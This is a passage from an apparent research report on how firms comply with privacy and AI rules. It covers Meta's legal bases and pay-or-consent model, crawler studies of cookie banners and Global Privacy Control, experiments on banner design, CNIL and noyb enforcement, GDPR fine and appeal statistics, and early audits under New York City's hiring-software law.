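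This is good evidence that Meta had official support for its reading, so it is hard to infer bad faith from its reliance on contract alone. But European regulators had already written in 2014 that contract does not cover processing that a company unilaterally imposes on its users, and the final guidelines of October 2019 were stricter than the Irish authority's position. Meta kept relying on contract for another 42 months. A company might reasonably trust the authority handling its case over general guidelines, but that does not explain why Meta failed to tell users clearly what its legal basis was, a failure that even the Irish authority condemned. Irish support for contract also does not explain the switch to legitimate interests, which came after the board had overruled the Irish position.

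Meta can cite the court's remark about a fee in defence of pay-or-consent. National authorities were also divided, according to Wolters Kluwer, with some accepting Meta's subscription model and others calling it unlawful. Meta's reading of the GDPR was therefore defensible in November 2023. The model is harder to defend under the Digital Markets Act, which the EU had adopted 14 months earlier and which calls for a less personalised alternative. Meta launched the subscription shortly before it had to comply with that law, and offered people who refused tracking only a paid version.

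Meta also complains that the requirements kept changing. In its March 2025 compliance report, it objected to requests that "go beyond what is written in the law" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission's approach*). The complaint has some merit for the period after 2023. The board published its opinion five months after Meta launched the subscription, and the Commission was still assessing the 2024 option when it issued the fine. Barczentewicz adds that the Commission was willing to disregard the economic harm its enforcement causes gatekeepers. According to Wolters Kluwer, Commission officials have said that Meta has a right to make money but not to a particular level of profit.

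No regulator had asked Meta to tell people they were "all set" before they had seen all their options, so changing requirements do not explain that screen. Meta may have designed it carelessly, but it could have seen how many users left at that point. The uptake data that the Commission requested could help settle the question. If many more people chose less personalised ads after Meta removed the screen in January 2026, the screen had probably been keeping them from a choice that the law gave them.

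## Measuring consent banners and opt-outs from outside

Because anyone can load a web page, researchers can test thousands of sites without waiting for a complaint and estimate how common a practice is. Court records, leaks and regulators' decisions, by contrast, come from cases that somebody chose to pursue. Most of this work concerns cookie banners, where websites ask for the consent that the EU cookie rules require. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use cookies to recognise the same person on different sites.

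### How a crawl works

Researchers use a crawler, a program that opens pages in a browser and records what happens. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues built one that can handle almost any banner (*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, 2024). They started with 97,090 websites popular in 15 countries and connected through German internet addresses so that the sites would respond as they do to European visitors.

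On each page, the crawler looked for elements that lay on top of the rest or matched a list that ad blockers use. It kept those that mentioned cookies in a sentence with a verb, which ruled out bare links to a cookie policy. It then sorted the banner's buttons into accept, reject, close, save and settings. It kept a label such as "reject" only if clicking the button made the banner disappear.

The crawler repeated the visit for each choice the banner allowed: accepting, refusing, closing the banner, saving the default settings and doing nothing. Each time, it opened more pages and scrolled down them, because many cookies appear only then. A separate model sorted the cookies by purpose. If advertising or analytics cookies were present after the crawler clicked "reject", the researchers counted the refusal as ignored. Some teams also record network requests, which show which outside companies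 a page contacts.

Bouhoula and colleagues checked 500 sites by hand to see how often the crawler was wrong. Five of the 54 ignored refusals it reported were false alarms. In one case it had misclassified a close button as a reject button, and in the other four, public databases did not list the cookies as advertising or analytics. It also missed 29 of the 78 real cases, so it undercounted this violation overall. Its reports of missing banners were less reliable, with about 22% false, mostly because the crawler had failed to detect the banner.

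Even a correct observation needs legal interpretation. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) points out that a visitor who ignores a banner has refused consent in Germany or Spain but remains opted in under California's rules. The same cookie may therefore be illegal in Germany and lawful in California. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) sorts banner designs by legality but describes several only as "likely" compliant or non-compliant.

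A crawler also records only what reaches the browser. It cannot follow data sent from the website's servers to an advertiser, read the contract between the two, or show why a refusal failed.

### Crawls from 2019 to 2024

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues crawled the 10,000 most visited websites in Britain in September 2019. Their tool could read the banners on 680 of them, all supplied by five large vendors of ready-made banners, known as consent management platforms. Only 11.8% met the study's three minimum requirements: users had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was already ticked. About a third of the sites treated behaviour such as scrolling or merely visiting as consent, and half had no button for refusing everything.

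Where a reject-all button existed, users usually needed an extra click to reach it, but no site put its accept-all button behind an extra click. Confusion alone is a poor explanation for this one-sided pattern, but the pattern could come from the vendors' templates rather than from a decision at each site.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) checked whether the consent websites recorded matched what visitors chose. It examined sites using a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, for recording which companies may use a visitor's data and for what. Of 28,257 European websites, 1,426 used this standard, and 141 of those recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. In closer tests of 560 sites, 27 recorded full consent after the visitor had refused. When boxes ticked in advance and banners with no way to refuse are also counted,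 304 of the 560 (54%) had at least one suspected violation.

By that measure, only about 5% of sites ignored a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues later tested sites that used the same standard, and 82% of those with a reject button set advertising or analytics cookies after the crawler had clicked it. The mix of vendors using the standard may have changed between the two studies. But the main reason for the gap is probably that Matte and colleagues checked what a site had recorded, while Bouhoula and colleagues checked which cookies it set, and a site can record a refusal correctly and still track the visitor.

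In the 2024 study, 65% of all sites with a reject button set such cookies after a refusal. If 9% of those reports were false alarms, as in the hand-checked sample, the figure would be about 59%, not counting the cases the crawler missed. Of the sites whose banners had an accept button, 57% had no reject button.

### What changed by 2025 and 2026

Crawls from different years are hard to compare because researchers choose different sites and count different things. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying one test to archived copies of the same websites. It follows 2,479 European sites that had a banner continuously from September 2018 to September 2024. The share offering both accept and reject options rose from 2.94% to 30.66%, growing fastest in 2022 and 2024.

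The archive method missed almost half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, so they treat their figures as a lower bound. But the test was lenient about reject buttons, counting them even if users had to open a second screen to find them. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, crawled 14,000 sites between January and October 2025 to look for newer obstacles. Of the 838 EU sites where they found a banner, 44% set cookies before the visitor had chosen and 23% set them after a refusal. Bouhoula's 65% counted only sites with a reject button, so the lower figure here does not show that conduct has improved. They found no way to withdraw consent on 358 of the 838 sites, and 275 of the other 480 made withdrawing harder than consenting. About 8% of the banners asked visitors to pay if they refused, as Meta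 did from 2023.

Some of these results call for caution. The study reports no banner that hid the reject option behind a further screen, yet also reports that refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of EU banners. It classifies 19 designs as dark patterns, which push users towards a choice they would not otherwise make. The most common, on 99% of banners, was the lack of a plain definition of cookies, but the authors concede that the law does not explicitly require one in every case.

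Refusing also does little about cookies from earlier visits. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that websites deleted only a few existing tracking cookies when a visitor refused. After a reload, browsers still sent about three-quarters of the tracking cookies they had sent before the visitor responded to the banner. Reject buttons have become much more common, but there is no equally good evidence that they have become more effective.

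### The browser signal and California's enforcement cases

California lets companies sell personal data until a consumer tells them to stop. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that sends this instruction to every site automatically. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains that businesses covered by the state's privacy act must then stop selling and sharing the person's data. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as other states that require businesses to respect the signal. Because the user never sees a banner, a website cannot use button design to discourage opting out.

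Before researchers tested the signal, they studied websites' opt-out links and forms, and *PrivAudit* (2026) summarises the results. In one study, only about 2% of 500,000 sites displayed the "Do Not Sell" link that the law requires. The law applies only to businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make half their revenue from selling such data. Outsiders often cannot tell which businesses meet these thresholds, so the other 98% did not necessarily break the law. Another team completed the full opt-out process on 330 websites, and nearly 30% of the requests failed. An audit of the advertising industry's own opt-out system found that 90% of advertising and analytics domains never checked whether a user had opted out.

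To test whether a site honors GPC, a crawler loads the site, turns on the signal and checks whether the site changes its stored privacy code to "opted out". Hausladen and colleagues tested about 11,700 sites this way in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that fewer than half of those with a readable code fully opted users out. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) used the same crawler on American banks' websites and found 64 that respected the signal, or roughly 3% if the sample was about 2,070 banks, as the study's other percentages imply. Banks are a poor guide to other businesses because a separate federal law governs much of their customer data.

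A site's privacy code may record an opt-out that its advertising partners ignore. A crawler also may not be able to tell whether data sent after an opt-out is lawful. The site may lawfully keep sending data to a "service provider", a company whose contract forbids it to use the data for its own purposes, but the crawler cannot read that contract. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) quotes a finding that turning on the GPC signal reduced the tracking cookies sent before any interaction with a banner by 30% on average. The paper also shows sites, including the technology magazine Ars Technica, that tell visitors they have applied the signal.

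California's attorney general brought the first public case over the GPC signal in 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Sephora's website said it did not sell personal information. The attorney general argued that Sephora sold it by letting other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services, and that turning on GPC had no effect. Sephora paid $1.2 million and admitted no wrongdoing. The dispute was partly about wording. Few shoppers would call such an exchange a sale, but the act's definition includes exchanges for something other than money.

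Several cases followed in 2025. The health website Healthline paid $1.55 million over opt-outs that did not work, and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million, partly for ignoring signals such as GPC. Honda paid $632,500, partly over a privacy tool that required two steps to refuse but only one to accept.

The case Disney settled for $2.75 million in February 2026 is the closest of these to hostile compliance. According to the attorney general, Disney honoured GPC requests but applied them only to the device and service a person was using, even when the person was logged in to an account that Disney could recognise elsewhere. From January 2027, a further California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal of this kind, which should make these signals much more common.

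### Experiments on banner design

Crawls can count the banners that hide the reject button, but measuring how much this changes people's choices requires an experiment. Nouwens and colleagues ran an early one with 40 people in the United States, using a browser extension that added banners to the sites participants visited in everyday browsing. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

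*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 3,947 people in France to one of six banners on invented shopping sites. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) studied 563 Americans on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of normal browsing. The study's browser extension passed each choice on to the real site where it could, so the decisions had consequences.

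| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Effect of hiding the reject button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 | Normal browsing | Consent rose by 22 to 23 points |
| Bielova and colleagues | 3,947 | Invented shops | Refusing or customising fell from 17% to 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues | 563 | Assigned sites | Refusals fell by 17.8 points, from 24% |
| Farronato and colleagues | 563 | Normal browsing | Refusals fell by 9.4 points, from 14% |

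The two larger studies found smaller changes in percentage points only because fewer people refused in the first place. In both, hiding the refuse button eliminated at least two-thirds of refusals. A website can therefore offer a working opt-out and still prevent most people who would otherwise refuse from using it.

Visual tricks had less effect. In the French experiment, highlighting the accept button made no significant difference, perhaps because people already accepted out of habit. In the American experiment, changing colour and order shifted acceptance by less than four points. But *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes experiments with more than 80,000 users that found a large effect from ticking boxes in advance. Nouwens and colleagues report that this raised acceptance in that research from 0.16% to 83.55%.

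Even on a neutral banner, people's choices may not match what they want. In the French study, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, but 17% refused or customised when the two buttons looked the same. When the buttons instead read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", 47% did so. Hiding the reject button also affected choices on other sites. Of the people who had seen two banners with a hidden reject button, 10% refused or customised on a neutral third banner, compared with 19% of those who had seen only neutral banners. The third banner came minutes later, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

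Farronato and colleagues found more willingness to share data. More than 60% of their participants accepted all cookies on a neutral banner, so not every consent is the product of manipulation. Many others closed the banner. About half of the participants thought this rejected cookies, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. The researchers estimate that letting users choose once in their browser would benefit them far more than any banner design, mainly by saving them time.

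Choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser or search engine, can change very little even when they are fair. In a 2025 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues with 2,354 American computer users, making Google users choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by 1.1 percentage points. Of those who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back. Low take-up of an alternative, as with the browser screen that Microsoft once had to show in Europe, therefore does not prove that a firm sabotaged the remedy.

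### The French orders and noyb's complaints

On 31 December 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Both companies let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. Facebook labelled the button that completed a refusal "Accept cookies". The CNIL gave the companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting for users in France, after which each would owe €100,000 for every day of delay.

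Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU. Meta made similar changes outside France, according to Dimova and colleagues. These changes came much faster than most changes under competition law. The CNIL's order described a specific design, and a reject button is easy to build and for anyone to check. The regulator could also act alone, because the cookie rules do not require it to defer to a company's lead authority in Ireland.

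Other websites seem to have responded. In the French part of Dimova's sample, 16% more sites complied by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. Compliance had not risen comparably after the CNIL's earlier recommendation on cookies or after its grace period ended in March 2021. By September 2024, 42% of the French sites had a reject option, against 31% in the whole European sample. The French figures come from only 81 sites, and one author works at the CNIL. But the timing fits the deterrence model, in which a large fine on a well-known company makes others think punishment has become more likely.

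The comparison between countries is less clear. Countries with more cookie cases tended to have more compliant sites, but compliance was more strongly linked to published guidance. Yet 43% of sites complied in Slovakia, which had no recorded cases or national guidance, possibly because site operators there copied changes made elsewhere. Denmark had the highest compliance rate, 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines.

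noyb tried a cheaper method. It wrote software that scanned websites for unlawful banners and drafted a complaint for each. In May 2021 it sent more than 500 drafts to companies, most of them customers of the vendor OneTrust, with instructions for fixing the settings and a month to do so. By noyb's count, the companies fixed 42% of the violations in that time, but 82% of them still had at least one. It then filed 422 formal complaints, which led European regulators to set up a joint task force on banners.

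Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because sites without a vendor also improved in 2022 after the French fines. The early fixes are better evidence of noyb's influence, because they came within weeks of a letter to the company.

There is no sign that websites later removed their reject buttons, and the share offering one was still rising when the archive study ended. Google's record is more mixed, because it corrected the banners the CNIL named much sooner than a similar design elsewhere in its services. In September 2025 the CNIL fined it €325 million, partly for steering people who were creating a Google account towards cookies for personalised advertising. Google did not make refusal as easy as acceptance during account creation until October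 2023, almost two years after the order about its websites.

### Careless websites and ready-made banners

Many of these failures may not come from hostility. A small hotel that installs a ready-made banner is unlikely to know what each setting does. Nouwens and colleagues found that some vendors' setup tools let European customers choose implied consent, which EU law does not recognise. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites research that found dark patterns in the banners of the five leading vendors. In Dimova's 2024 data, 55% of Cookiebot's banners had a reject option, compared with 13% of those from Cookies Consent, a free tool, and 27% of those that websites built themselves.

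Regulators also gave conflicting advice. Dimova and colleagues quote guidance from the Italian authority that a visitor's first action on a site must be to give consent and "may never consist in refusing". The operator of an Italian site without a reject button on its first screen could reasonably have believed it was following the rules.

Bouhoula and colleagues compared websites by popularity within each country and found that the most popular sites were more likely to show a cookie banner but also more likely to ignore refusals. Among sites that used tracking cookies, 24% of the top 1,000 had no banner, compared with 56% of the least popular group. Among sites with a reject button, 70% of the most popular ignored refusals, compared with 57% of the least popular. The researchers describe this as a façade of compliance. A more innocent explanation is that large sites may use more outside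 tools and so have more that can go wrong, but they also have the staff to test for such failures, as a university team did for all of them. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, in part because its site kept setting and reading cookies after visitors had clicked "refuse all".

Blaming the vendor has not worked as a legal defence. In May 2025 California's privacy agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its opt-out tool had been broken for 40 days, and held the company responsible even though another firm supplied the tool. The decision does not establish whether anyone acted in bad faith. Dimova and colleagues found that vendors responded little to enforcement and that website owners made most of the improvements. A vendor that knows its default settings are unlawful and keeps offering them is harder to excuse than a website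 owner that trusted it, but regulators have mostly pursued website owners.

Ignoring a refusal also falls outside the strict definition of hostile compliance, because it is an ordinary violation, or concealment if a firm does it on purpose. A reject button on the second screen fits the definition better, at least for the years before regulators ruled on it, because the site offers a choice and the firm can argue that the law never said where to put the button. The crawls therefore give a good estimate of how many websites fail a test, but only a loose upper limit on how many were designed to defeat the law.

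noyb's letters suggest how to narrow that range. Every company that got one had been told what to fix, so a second crawl a few months later would separate most of the careless sites from the unwilling ones. Researchers could make the test stronger by choosing at random which sites get a letter, since the rest would show how many banners improve without one.

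## What the totals of data protection enforcement show

Crawls can estimate how many websites break a rule, but a firm deciding how to respond to that rule also wants to know what happens to violators. For the GDPR, the enforcement totals roughly show this. Since May 2018, national authorities have been able to fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Enough cases have finished to show how often authorities impose fines, how long that takes and whether companies pay.

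### Fines imposed

National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, citing the European Data Protection Board. The best-known running totals come from law firms. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counts €7.1 billion up to January 2026, while CMS put the total at about €6.11 billion in spring 2026. DLA Piper's figure includes some French fines under the cookie rules and a €746 million fine against Amazon that a court has since annulled. Both totals omit fines that authorities keep confidential.

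Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion, or 57%, of DLA Piper's total because many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters there. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public list, *Fines*, had 35 entries in April 2026. Grouping them by company shows that few firms make up the total.

| Company | Entries | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, including Instagram and WhatsApp | 9 | €2,849.5 million | 70.6% |
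| TikTok | 2 | €875 million | 21.7% |
| LinkedIn | 1 | €310 million | 7.7% |
| All others | 23 | €3.8 million | 0.1% |

CMS gives an average fine of €2.28 million across Europe, which implies about 2,700 recorded fines. The 12 recorded Irish fines against Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn make up about two-thirds of the total value. Without those 12, the average would fall to about €0.8 million.

### Fines collected

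By April 2026 the Irish authority had collected 21 of the 35 fines, worth €20.1 million, or 0.5% of the total value imposed. Most of that came from a €17 million fine that Meta paid over a series of data breaches. Every larger fine was under appeal. By September the total imposed had risen to about €4.5 billion, and companies had paid barely €20 million of it, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

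None of the money is due yet, although the newspaper had earlier described the authority as being "owed" it. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the authority must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and can then demand payment within 28 days. If the company appeals, the authority has to wait for the outcome. The GDPR does not require this arrangement, and in France an appeal does not normally suspend a fine.

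A company that expects to lose an appeal can still profit from filing one if it earns more on the unpaid fine than it spends on lawyers. The technology firms' contested fines on the April list came to €4,017.5 million. If the firms can earn 3% a year on that money and no court adds interest, each year of appeals is worth about €120 million to them in total, four times the Irish authority's annual budget.

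Google challenged a €403 million fine in November 2026, seven weeks after the authority announced it (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). Tinder's owner was in court within three days of when its €11 million fine was announced (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

Some appeals succeed, so stalling cannot explain them all. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over targeted advertising, after an investigation opened in 2019. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, but the country's Administrative Court annulled it a year later. The court confirmed most of the breaches it examined, PPC Land (2026) reports, but found that the authority had not done two analyses that EU case law now requires. The courts had in effect changed what they required of the regulator, which must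 start those analyses from scratch, seven years after it opened the case.

Courts have also reduced or annulled smaller fines. In 2020 a German court cut a €9.55 million fine against the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000, and an Austrian court annulled an €18 million fine against the national postal service. By contrast, in Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026 and agreed to pay a £12.7 million fine from 2023, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). A company with no European office may never pay. Several authorities have penalised Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but DLA Piper notes that enforcing those penalties remains difficult.

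### The expected penalty per complaint

Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded 2,569 complaints in 2025 and imposed four fines totalling €530,773,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One fine, against TikTok, was for €530 million. The other three were against a government department, an education board and a university.

| Fines counted | Amount | Amount per complaint concluded |
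|---|---|---|
| All fines imposed in 2025 | €530,773,000 | €206,600 |
| All except TikTok's | €773,000 | €301 |
| Fines from 2025 collected by April 2026 | €125,000 | €49 |

The four Irish fines equal 0.16% of the complaints concluded. This figure overstates how often complaints lead to fines, because it assumes that every fine resulted from a complaint. Irish fines come out of formal inquiries, and the Irish authority opened the TikTok inquiry on its own initiative. Across the EU, 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to the campaign group noyb's calculation from the authorities' own statistics.

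The average of €206,600 doesn't reflect any company's actual risk, because a typical company that ignores a customer's request can expect a letter from the authority, while a very large one runs a small risk of an enormous fine. A single complaint about Meta led to a draft decision in October 2025 with a possible fine of up to €430 million. Meta went to court before the decision was final and lost on every ground, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The judge held that the authority can use an inquiry into one person's complaint to change a company's general practices.

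A low rate of fines also does not prove that an authority is lenient, because many complaints involve cases where few people would want a large fine. Of the complaints the Irish authority received under the GDPR, 42% were about requests for a copy of personal data and 17% about requests to delete it. The authority says that most of the complaints about access grew out of another problem, such as a quarrel with an employer or poor customer service. It resolves many of them by reminding the organisation of its duties. In 2025 its staff made 13 visits to organisations that had not answered at all, including restaurants and a doctor's surgery.

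Cross-border complaints are the most likely to concern large platforms. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Ireland received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025 and concluded 208, so it received about 50% more than it concluded.

### How long cases take

Most inquiries on the Irish list have a reference number that appears to contain the year and month they began. TikTok's, for example, is IN-21-9-2, and the authority opened that inquiry in September 2021. Ten of the fines against large technology companies have such a number. Their inquiries took 19 to 74 months to reach a decision, with a median of about three years. These figures understate the usual wait because the list cannot include inquiries that were still open.

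Two of those have since ended. The Google inquiry, which began in 2020, concerned location data that Google processed between 2018 and 2020. Consumer groups had complained about the practice in 2018, and the fine came in September 2026. Rudl reported in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* (2026) ("Only 400 million for Google's years of lawbreaking") that the groups' federation, BEUC, welcomed the decision but said that acting so late can do as much harm as not acting. The Tinder inquiry ran from January 2020 to October 2026, or 81 months.

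Appeals come on top. WhatsApp's €225 million fine dates from August 2021 and was still under appeal 56 months later.

### The lead authority system and its reform

Most explanations of the delay start with the lead authority system, also called the one-stop shop. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. That authority drafts a decision, and its counterparts in other countries have four weeks to object. The system spares companies from 27 separate investigations of the same conduct, but a complaint from Norway or Spain can wait years for a decision from the Irish authority.

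Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to confront companies it depends on. Rudl notes that three corporations, presumably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, reportedly pay almost half of the country's corporation tax. The Irish authority has imposed eight of the ten largest data protection fines in Europe, which is evidence against such reluctance but does not rule it out, because Meta's advertising fines rose only after other authorities had objected to the Irish drafts.

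A lack of money is another possible cause. The Irish authority's budget for 2025 was €29.12 million, less than Meta's revenue for two hours, and it had 295 staff at the end of the year. Its funding rose by about 4% that year, while new cases rose by 45%, partly because people were using AI to write their complaints. The authority keeps nothing from its fines, which go to the Irish treasury.

Most of the delay in the TikTok case came before the other authorities could formally object. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Irish authority took from September 2021 to February 2025, about 41 of the case's 43 months, to send out its draft. The final decision followed about two months later. Meta's advertising case was also slow to reach a draft, but the disagreement afterwards lasted much longer.

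Part of the delay in Irish cases must come from how the Irish authority investigates and which cases it puts first, because some purely national inquiries have also been slow. The inquiries into the University of Limerick and a Dublin education board, which have reference numbers from July 2019, took about six years each, with no foreign authority to hold them up. An inquiry into the national health service was quicker, taking 27 months from May 2024 to August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Data Protection Commission announces Final Decision*.

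National authorities have also applied different tests for accepting a complaint and given complainants different rights to see the file and comment on it. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to align these procedures in cross-border cases from 2 April 2027. It sets common requirements for complaints, gives both sides a right to be heard before the decision, and requires the lead authority to share a summary of the main issues early. It also lets a complaint end early if the company fixes the problem and the complainant does not object.

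The most important change is a deadline for the lead authority's draft, normally 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under a simplified procedure, the limit is 12 months. If these limits had applied to the TikTok inquiry from its opening, the draft would have been due by December 2022, or a year later with the full extension, but it came in February 2025. The deadline targets the stage where most of that case's delay occurred. During the negotiations, noyb argued that the new rules would make procedures more complicated and could slow them down. The rules also leave appeals and the collection of fines to national law, so a faster Irish decision could still spend years in the Irish courts.

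### Changes without fines

Authorities can also order a company to change its practices, and companies sometimes fight these orders harder than the fines. The Irish authority ordered TikTok to stop sending Europeans' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. In November 2025 the High Court suspended that order during the appeal. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the court reasoned that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026.

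In June the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but told the authority to reconsider the suspension. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* describes the suspension as the part that matters commercially to TikTok. More than a year after the authority's decision, TikTok had neither paid the fine nor stopped the transfers.

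In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest fine under the GDPR, and gave it five months to suspend transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Meta avoided the suspension because the European Commission approved a new framework in July, before the deadline, that gave it a lawful way to transfer the data.

Urgent court action has worked faster. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected since May, and it made the commitment permanent in September. X paid no fine, and the agreement did not settle whether such training was lawful in general. The authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in 2025.

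Companies also change their products while an inquiry is under way. Google changed how it handles user data before its 2026 fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The Irish inquiry may have contributed, but Google had other reasons, including a $391.5 million settlement with 40 American states in 2022 over its location tracking.

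Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, that each one used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the number had fallen by 15% for EU visitors. No authority had yet imposed a large fine, so websites must have been reacting to the law itself or to the fear of enforcement. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, although websites still used fewer advertising companies, the group that regulators watched most closely. Websites had also tended to drop smaller suppliers first, which temporarily increased the relative share of Google and Facebook.

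Other studies found changes that lasted longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, compares European and American customers of a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. Aridor, Che and Salz found that the law reduced the number of consumers an outside firm could observe on travel websites by about 12.5%, although the firm could follow the remaining consumers for longer. None of these studies tests whether the remaining data use was lawful, but they show that many firms gave up data even though their chance of a fine was tiny. A simple comparison of gains and expected penalties would not predict this.

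### What the fines were for

Total fines cannot measure compliance, because they leave out violations that nobody found and cases that authorities chose not to pursue. A total can rise because there were more violations, because the authority had more staff, or because one old case ended. The fall in Irish fines from €1.55 billion in 2023 to €652 million in 2024 and €531 million in 2025 does not show a matching improvement in compliance. The 2023 figure includes Meta's record fine, and almost all of the 2025 figure comes from an inquiry that began in 2021.

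Hostility is even harder to infer from the totals. Sorting the entries on the Irish list by subject shows that much of the money comes from cases that have little to do with hostility.

| Main subject | Entries | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the United States and China | 2 | €1,730 million | 42.8% |
| Children's data on Instagram and TikTok | 2 | €750 million | 18.6% |
| Legal basis for advertising and other uses | 3 | €705.5 million | 17.5% |
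| Security failures and leaked data | 4 | €624 million | 15.5% |
| Unclear information from WhatsApp | 1 | €225 million | 5.6% |
| All others | 23 | €3.8 million | 0.1% |

In the largest case, Meta had relied on standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The Irish authority found that these could not make up for weaknesses in American law, because Meta could not prevent surveillance by US agencies. Meta could have kept the data in Europe, at great expense, but it did not create the conflict between the two legal systems. A hacked database or a badly stored password usually results from negligence. The disputes over legal basis, including those over Meta's advertising, come closest to hostile compliance and make up less than a fifth of the total.

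Tinder's conduct looks more like hostile compliance than the conduct behind most of the larger fines. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and Tinder offered a "Download My Data" tool that tens of thousands of users tried during the period under review. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the tool left out some categories of data without telling users and gave only summaries of others. Users had no way of knowing that the file was incomplete, so they had little reason to complain. The Commission said that such a tool need not include everything if the company is open about what is missing. It did not say in its announcement whether Tinder's owner left the data out on purpose. The €11 million fine adds about 0.2% to the Irish total.

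## First evidence on compliance with AI laws

Most laws written for AI are too recent to have enforcement totals like the GDPR's. The longest record comes from New York City, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023. The evidence on companies that develop AI models so far consists of the documents they publish, a lawsuit, two allegations against OpenAI and a few outside reviews.

### New York City's hiring law

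New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated employment decision tools, which score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and gender bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool. The City Council passed the law in 2021, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

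The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

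In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. Researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. *Null Compliance* (2024) gives the results for 391 employers.

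| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Other early counts were also low. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies about two months after enforcement began. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months.

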